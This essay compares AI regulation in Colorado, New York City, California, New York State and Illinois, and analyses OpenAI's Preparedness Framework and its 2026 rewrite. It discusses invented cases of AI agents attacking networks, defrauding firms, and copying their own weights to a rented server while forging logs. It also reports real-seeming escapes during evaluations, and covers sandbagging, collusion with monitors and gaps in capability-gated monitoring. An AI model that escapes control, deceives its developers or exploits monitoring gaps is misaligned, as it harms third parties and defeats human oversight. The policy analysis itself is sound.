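The new act sets more specific requirements for human review than the old one. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to override the decision, look at the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the software's output.

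The act covers a tool only if its output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Byte Back (2026) describes two tests that the attorney general proposed in August for when a person's judgment is independent enough to take a tool outside the act. It predicts that companies will find one test easier to satisfy than the other with their current tools.

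Lobbying over the rules continued into the autumn. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for a narrower presumption of influence and at least a year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the final version.

The manager with the 300 CVs is a borderline case under the new act. The act exempts conversational software whose usage policy forbids consequential decisions, provided no "person" configures or intends it for use in such decisions. An employer that uses an agent to rank applicants is such a person, so it would probably still have to give applicants a notice and an explanation. The agent's developer would not have to give the employer documentation, because that duty covers only uses for which the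 developer marketed, configured or licensed the product.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company that can correct a violation usually gets 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of a full-time post.

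### Why the assessments disappeared

Legislators kept the duties that an official can check in one applicant's file, such as sending an explanation within 30 days. They dropped the duties that required a company to look across many decisions and judge whether the pattern was unlawful, which is much harder to do and to check.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation, though. An employer that records applicants' sex can calculate selection rates in minutes, and New York City had required such figures for almost three years by the time Colorado repealed its act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in the EU's agreement to delay its own AI law and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds that many in the technology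 industry expected companies to avoid Colorado because of the act's requirements.

xAI's complaint about vagueness does partly concern tractability. A company told to prevent "unlawful" impact has to guess how large a gap between groups a court would accept. Legislators could have met that objection by setting a figure or prescribing a test, but they removed the duty altogether. That suggests cost and political pressure mattered more than any belief that companies couldn't measure discrimination.

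Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older civil-rights laws, and an applicant can sue under them. The new notices should make these lawsuits easier to start. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The new act voids contract terms that would shift one party's liability for its own discrimination onto the other, except when a compliant developer's tool is used in a way the developer did not intend.

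But the explanation covers only the applicant's own case. A woman who learns that a program influenced her rejection can't tell from the letter whether the program scored men with similar CVs higher. Under the old act, the attorney general could have demanded the employer's impact assessment, and a good assessment would have included that comparison.

### New York City's single number

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the law has applied since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

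The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job. The tool selects 120 of the men (60%) and 42 of the women (42%). The women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70.

A ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to detect unfair employment tests. The tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without violating the city's law. But the published ratio would be useful evidence for anyone who sued for discrimination.

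Some tools score every applicant and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 260 men and 240 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men and 10 are women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the ratio in the audit is still 0.92.

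### What the ratio misses

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. A tool that marks applicants down for career gaps could reject people who have been seriously ill far more often than others, and the published figures wouldn't have to include this difference.

Ratios for small groups are unstable. If the most-selected group has a rate of 60% and another group has only ten applicants, the ratio is 0.83 when the tool selects five of them and 0.67 when it selects four, so one applicant's result can move the ratio across the four-fifths mark. The city's rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a very large group, many people can be harmed even when the ratio is above 0.80. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool selects 60% of the men and 49% of the women, the ratio is 0.82, but 1,100 fewer women than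 men are selected.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the decisions were sound. A program that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1, and a low ratio might reflect a real difference in qualifications between two groups. US discrimination law deals with this at a later stage, when an employer can defend a selection method by showing that the job requires it.

The calculation leaves out people who never apply. In the earlier example, the tool selected 42 of 100 women, which gave them an impact ratio of 0.70. If 30 of the 58 women it would have rejected hear about the tool and don't apply, it selects the same 42 women out of 70. Their selection rate rises to 60% and their impact ratio to 1.00, so deterring applicants makes the tool look perfectly fair.

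Auditors also have considerable freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave them, or a standards body, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also allows the audit to omit some periods of past data if the summary discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits under the law while building software to automate them. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), lists data reliability and the choice of metrics among the problems they met.

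### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

This matters only if employers publish the number. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (fewer than one for every twenty employers) and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer with no audit might use no such tool, might have concluded that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a result Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

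In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also mentions limited proactive enforcement and inconsistent handling of complaints. The department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

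Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit if they don't know the employer used a tool that needed one, and an employer that posts no audit may well not notify applicants about the tool either. The council chose a harm that anyone with the records can measure, but it let employers decide whether they had to measure it.

### The case for a civil-rights approach, and where it stops

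The best argument for defining AI harm as discrimination is that the law on discrimination already exists. American courts have spent decades deciding what counts as a protected trait, which comparisons are fair and when an employer's reasons are good enough. People also lose jobs and homes to discrimination now, so regulators don't need to forecast a disaster or agree on its probability. Employers can reduce most of the harm by retraining a biased tool or no longer using it.

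The approach works less well when any of its elements is missing. If every employer's software rejects someone because of a career gap, those decisions harm that person, but a career gap is not in itself a protected trait. A tool that is equally unreliable for everyone harms many applicants without producing a difference between groups.

A teenager who comes to depend on a companion chatbot may be harmed even if no one has made a decision about them. Colorado addressed this risk in a separate law, the Chatbot Safety Act. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, and have a protocol for users at risk of suicide.

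This approach is least suited to loss of control. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, its victims would have no comparison group, and an audit of selection rates would not detect the danger. A legislature can keep hiring audits, but it needs a different category to prevent such an attack, and several states have written one for the most capable models.

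## California, New York and Illinois: catastrophe counted in deaths and dollars

California became the first state to enact a law on AI catastrophes when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its definitions. The three acts put duties on the companies that train the largest models and do not address hiring or lending.

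### Which companies SB 53 covers

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. By the approximation given earlier, a model with 500 billion parameters crosses California's threshold when trained on about 33 trillion tokens.

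A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model of this size or has started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a frontier safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

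A smaller frontier developer has to publish a few basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents. But the act's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine under it for failing to report an incident.

Revenue is easy to check, and the test spares start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, however capable its model. Legislators partly acknowledged this in the act's findings, writing that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may be needed then.

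### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a certain kind of harm. The harm must meet three conditions:

- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost.
- It arises from a single incident.
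- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators set exact figures for how severe the harm must be but used only the word "material" for how likely it must be. Suppose a company's experts think a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, about twice the threshold, but the company could argue that such a small chance is not material.

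SB 53's list of conduct resembles the EU code's four specified risks, but it omits manipulation and covers cyberattacks more narrowly. If a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in a bank's software and directs every step of the break-in, the attack seems to fall outside SB 53's definition because people supervised the conduct, however much money is lost. The EU code would cover the attack if it were large and sophisticated enough.

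The act also excludes several risks, including those from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere and those from lawful activity of the federal government, over which a state has little power. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property.

Legislators had good reason to require a single incident. The most popular models have so many users that even a rare fault would eventually injure 50 of them, so counting all the harm over a model's lifetime would have made almost every popular model a catastrophic risk. It is also easier to trace one large event to one model than to trace thousands of small ones. But the requirement excludes harm that builds up gradually through many separate events, however large the total.

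### What a company has to report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
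- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The deception clause also requires that the deception take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 names loss of control as a risk. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists evading control as one kind of conduct. But the company must report an actual loss of control only if at least one person is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model deceived the company in the way the deception clause describes. The company therefore usually would not have to report an escape that it catches in time.

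The act's emergency rule does not close this gap. A developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but the event must already count as a critical safety incident. If a model has escaped and is about to injure someone for the first time, the loss-of-control clause does not yet apply, so the 24-hour duty could arise only under the deception clause.

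The act's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more widely. It includes theft of a model's weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", even if nobody is injured. The wider definition affects which employees are protected, because the chapter covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't add to what the company must report. The difference may be deliberate, or it may be left over from a draft in which both definitions were wide.

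### Three invented cases

Suppose a company uses a frontier model as an agent to test the company's own network and leaves it running unsupervised over a weekend. The agent moves on to a freight company's systems and wipes its records, destroying $1.2 billion worth of data and equipment. The act counts intangible property, so the lost data is included in the damage. The agent has therefore caused more than $1 billion in damage in a single cyberattack without human supervision, and the model's developer must report the incident if the risk was foreseeable and material.

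If $300 million of the $1.2 billion were a fall in the freight company's share price, only $900 million would count, and the incident would be below the floor. If part of the loss were sales the company missed while its lorries stood idle, lawyers could argue about whether those sales are "property".

In the second case, agents built on one frontier model pose as suppliers and send false invoices to 10,000 small firms, with nobody supervising them. Each firm pays $200,000:

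10,000 × $200,000 = $2 billion

Theft by false pretence is on the act's list, and the total loss is much larger than in the cyberattack. But each fraud is only 1/5,000 of the $1 billion floor, so the outcome depends on whether the frauds count as a single incident, a term the act does not define. The attorney general could reasonably argue that they do if one agent sent all the invoices in one weekend as part of one plan. That argument would be very hard to make if hundreds of unconnected agents sent them over a year, and the developer would then probably have nothing to report.

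In the third case, a developer uses a model to manage its own servers. The model copies its weights to a rented computer in another country and runs there for nine days, until an engineer notices the bill and shuts it down. It injures nobody and damages nothing. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control both require an injury, and no catastrophic risk has materialised, so only the clause on deception could still apply.

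That clause applies only if the model used deception against its developer. A model that escaped through a connection somebody had left open deceived nobody, so the company has no duty to report the escape. Forging entries in the server logs to hide the copying would be deception. The company would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that can escape, tries to, and hides what it did looks like strong evidence of such a risk, but the company might reply that the copy only carried on with routine maintenance.

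It is also unclear whether the exclusion for evaluations would apply if the escape happened during a test of the model's hacking skills. On a literal reading it should not, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deceit, but a company could read the exclusion more broadly. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation.

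### SB 1047 and its near misses

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill a year before SB 53. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut a model down completely before they started to train it. They could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". From 2026, independent auditors would have checked developers' compliance every year.

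The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from certain weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain other causes. These included a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed with limited human supervision. The bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so the 10,000 frauds would have had a good chance of counting. Harm could also have counted if a model only gave a human attacker precise instructions. The bill covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity too, which would have let a court deal with a disaster that was not listed.

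SB 1047 also covered near misses. Developers had to report four kinds of incident, including the escape of a model's weights, when the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A company would therefore have had to report the escaped server manager if it or the attorney general thought the escape met that test, whether or not the model had lied to anyone. The deadline was 72 hours, according to the summary in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

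Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over concerns that it was "too broadly written and not appropriately risk based", according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it had an interest in how people understood the veto. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law, and as the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

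MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, amended SB 53 in July 2025 to incorporate the experts' findings. The Assembly amended it again on 5 September. The bill's official sponsors were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). Advocates of regulation therefore backed the narrower bill, presumably because they preferred a modest law to another veto.

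According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, SB 53 "capped a years-long lobbying battle". After a battle that long, companies probably influenced the result, but its length doesn't show who, if anyone, asked for the single-incident condition or the injury requirement. The clearest pressure came from the governor, who could veto the next bill as well.

### New York adopts California's definitions

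In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, which resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to report near misses, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

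Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

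Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable. A coding agent that installs a software library nobody asked for has engaged in behaviour "other than at the request of a user". Its developer would have had to judge whether each of a very large number of such trivial events was evidence of an increased risk of mass death. A cautious company might have sent the state thousands of useless reports. But legislators could have made the test more precise, for instance by listing events such as a model copying its own weights. Instead they dropped every near miss except deception, and the deception clause depends on a judgment about "materially increased" risk that is no more specific than the old one.

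The amendments lowered the RAISE Act's threshold from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, so the act now covers smaller disasters. But the original had no single-incident condition, and it counted damage to "rights in money or property", so the 10,000 frauds would have fitted it well. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

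The table sets the final versions beside the earlier ones.

| Law | Harm floor | Must companies report near misses? | Does it cover work before release? | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or, for most causes, $500 million | Yes | Yes, from before training | Yearly from 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | 100 people or $1 billion | Yes | Internal use, but not training | No |
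| SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Only deception of the developer | Yes, mainly through duties on internal use | No |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Only deception of the developer | Same as SB 53 | No |
| Illinois act (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Only deception of the developer | Same as SB 53 | Yearly from 2028 |

One strength of SB 53 is that it covers risks from a developer's own use of a model. These risks matter because a company's most capable model may spend months inside the company before any customer sees it. The original RAISE Act's definition of "deploy" also covered internal use, but exempted developing and evaluating models. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any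 assessment of such risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

New York's amended act also gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets the state write further rules. These changes strengthen enforcement but don't change what counts as harm, so the escaped server manager is no more reportable in New York than in California.

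### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework from 1 January 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year from then on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as otherwise closely tracking the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two states' laws.

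The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. It must have access to unredacted documents, but the company may require auditors to read them on site and take no copies. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

Auditors check whether a company has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release. An auditor can look for the test results and the date of the release decision, and report if the company skipped the test. If the company ran the test but it was too easy, the company has still complied. The audit does not directly cover the act's separate section on incident reporting, so an auditor would mainly see whether the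 company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate by 52 votes to 5, according to the local television station WAND. Anthropic said the bill builds on practices that leading laboratories already follow voluntarily. The two companies' support suggests that industry does not oppose every new duty, and also that the audit costs them little. A rule that every competitor must follow may even suit a company that already pays for outside reviews.

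### Why near misses dropped out

Deaths and dollars are easy to count, which explains fairly well why these acts use them to set a minimum level of harm, but not how the acts treat near misses. A company that finds a copy of its model on a rented computer knows what has happened and whose model it is, and it could report the event with little effort. Legislators in California and New York had also written and passed definitions that covered such events.

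Politics better explains California and New York, since both governors rejected the broader bills as they stood. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise attributes the shift in state bills from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Copying explains most of what happened afterwards. Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement and the exclusion of share prices, and added its own rules on audits.

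Companies legitimately benefit from identical definitions because they can prepare one assessment for three states. But any gap in California's wording now also exists in the New York and Illinois laws.

### "Trust but verify"

Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence before legislators decide on stricter rules. The idea comes from the expert group Newsom convened, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, sets out the argument at length.

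The case for disclosure laws starts from the speed at which AI changes. An early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check these disclosures, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three acts by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

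The argument is persuasive about frameworks. In 2025 nobody could have written a good statutory test, and expected it to last, for whether a model might help build a biological weapon. A law that makes each company publish its own test at least lets outsiders compare the tests. A large developer that breaks its own framework also faces a fine of up to $1 million.

Checking compliance is the weaker part of these laws. California does not require audits, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Starting in 2028, audits in Illinois will address part of this objection for companies that operate there.

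The argument applies least well to the reporting rules. Near misses are among the most useful evidence about a new danger, because investigators can learn from them before anyone dies. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence early, it is odd that a company must report most losses of control only after an injury. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, which could be empty even if several models had escaped that year without hurting anyone.

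Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers accept some of this. They report that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which can happen without injuring anyone or costing $1 billion. They write that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 expert group and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These connections don't make the argument wrong, and writers who simply served the companies probably wouldn't have asked for more incident reporting.

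Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their states' acts in yearly reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

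## Company safety frameworks: measurability as a condition of entry

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose most of the tests and thresholds. Companies were writing such frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published a framework of some kind.

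The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the conditions a risk must meet before the company will track it. One is that OpenAI can test for the relevant capability. Lawmakers have often relied on a similar condition without stating it.

### The five conditions

The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is far above SB 53's floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion. OpenAI leaves smaller harms to its other safety measures. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk is:

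- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- **Severe:** there is a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches the level above.
- **Net new:** the same outcome, at that scale or cost or by that kind of attacker, is not possible with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
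- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen meets all five criteria. The pathway to harm is clear, testers can check the model's laboratory advice, thousands of people could die, a novice with only a search engine in 2021 could not have done it, and nobody can undo the deaths.

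OpenAI's framework includes a measurable risk only if it also meets the other four conditions. Biased hiring is one of the easiest AI harms to measure, but it is excluded because employers discriminated long before 2021, a rejected applicant has not suffered a grave injury in OpenAI's sense, and a court can award compensation.

The "measurable" condition applies to capabilities, not to harm. OpenAI needs a test of whether a model can help a novice grow a virus, but does not need to estimate how many people would die as a result.

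The last condition favours irreversible harms, which makes sense for a policy about preparing, since a company can respond to a reversible harm when it appears. OpenAI notes that the conditions drew partly on a framework by Meta.

### What happens once OpenAI tracks a risk

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it and checks the results against scores chosen in advance as signs of danger. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

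Each tracked risk has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if, for instance, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and write working attacks for them without human help.

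OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Under the EU AI Act, an old model can drop out of the systemic-risk category when better models appear. OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents that for its own risk categories, but under this clause competitors' conduct can still affect the safeguards it requires.

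### Which risks met the conditions

OpenAI did not publish a result for each risk on each condition. The table gives the outcomes and the reasons it did publish.

| Risk | Outcome in April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Meets the conditions |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Meets the conditions |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
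| Long-range autonomy | Research category | Account of the threat not mature enough |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research category | Account of the threat not mature enough |
| Sandbagging | Research category | General reason only |
| Undermining safeguards | Research category | General reason only |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Impossible to study fully without classified information |
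| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Does not fit the conditions; needs solutions across society |

A research category is a capability that could contribute to severe harm but does not yet meet the conditions. OpenAI generally justifies these categories by saying that some capabilities need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others cause no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards. It promised to develop threat models and tests for the research categories.

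OpenAI did not track four risks that together cover much of what people mean by loss of control. The first, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication means that a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. A model sandbags when it performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. It undermines safeguards when it deceives its overseers, colludes with the models that monitor it, or plants weaknesses in safety software.

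OpenAI defines both sandbagging and undermining safeguards by "ability and propensity", but its "measurable" condition mentions only capabilities, so it is not obvious how a model's tendencies could qualify for the tracked list. Sandbagging is especially hard to handle because a model that does it well makes every other test less reliable. OpenAI proposes to find a way to measure the model's true performance, or else to assume the worst result consistent with the evidence.

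The proposed response to long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards begins only once a model is High or Critical in a tracked category. The table of responses contains no step for a model that is mediocre at hacking and biology but repeatedly disables its monitoring software. This order of priorities is reasonable because a weak model can do less damage, but it treats misbehaviour as important mainly when it makes some other danger worse.

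AI self-improvement shows how flexible the "measurable" condition can be. OpenAI describes the risk as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with "hard-to-predict" consequences, but it can measure how much a model speeds up research. One definition of Critical is sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace, for example a generation's worth of improvement in four weeks instead of about twenty. Nobody knows how many deaths or how much financial loss such a speed-up implies. OpenAI evidently accepted a loose proxy because it considered the risk important enough to include.

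### Why persuasion dropped out

Persuasion was one of the categories OpenAI tracked before April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would still address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

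The framework does not specify which condition persuasion failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A model that slowly shifted millions of people's opinions would meet neither test, because the damage would take months and people can change their minds again.

But this doesn't explain why persuasion did not become a research category, since OpenAI created that list for capabilities that fail the conditions but might still contribute to severe harm. A better explanation is OpenAI's other argument, that many of the challenges require solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws on labelling AI content. In other words, it doubted that a developer could reduce the harm much by testing a model before release. A company also benefits from having one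 fewer category that can delay a launch, but nothing OpenAI published shows whether that influenced the decision.

### The rewrite that began in August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September Astra became the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical (*Path to Astra*). The framework has no level above Critical, so a much more dangerous successor would get the same cyber rating as Astra.

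On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the text dated from 2023, when its Critical thresholds were still hypothetical. The company's reasons included Astra and a July break-in at Hugging Face by another unreleased model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) distinguishes changes the company had already made from those it planned. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Many Astra workloads had yet to be moved to more secure systems, while others had resumed. OpenAI promised only to "evolve" its framework to connect monitoring, alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend)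 and security across training and deployment.

The new monitoring system uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

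The reason for the new system shows a weakness in choosing safeguards by capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a company applies a safeguard only to models it believes are dangerous, a dangerous model that it underestimates will go without the safeguard. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. This is still a capability threshold, but it is much lower than Critical.

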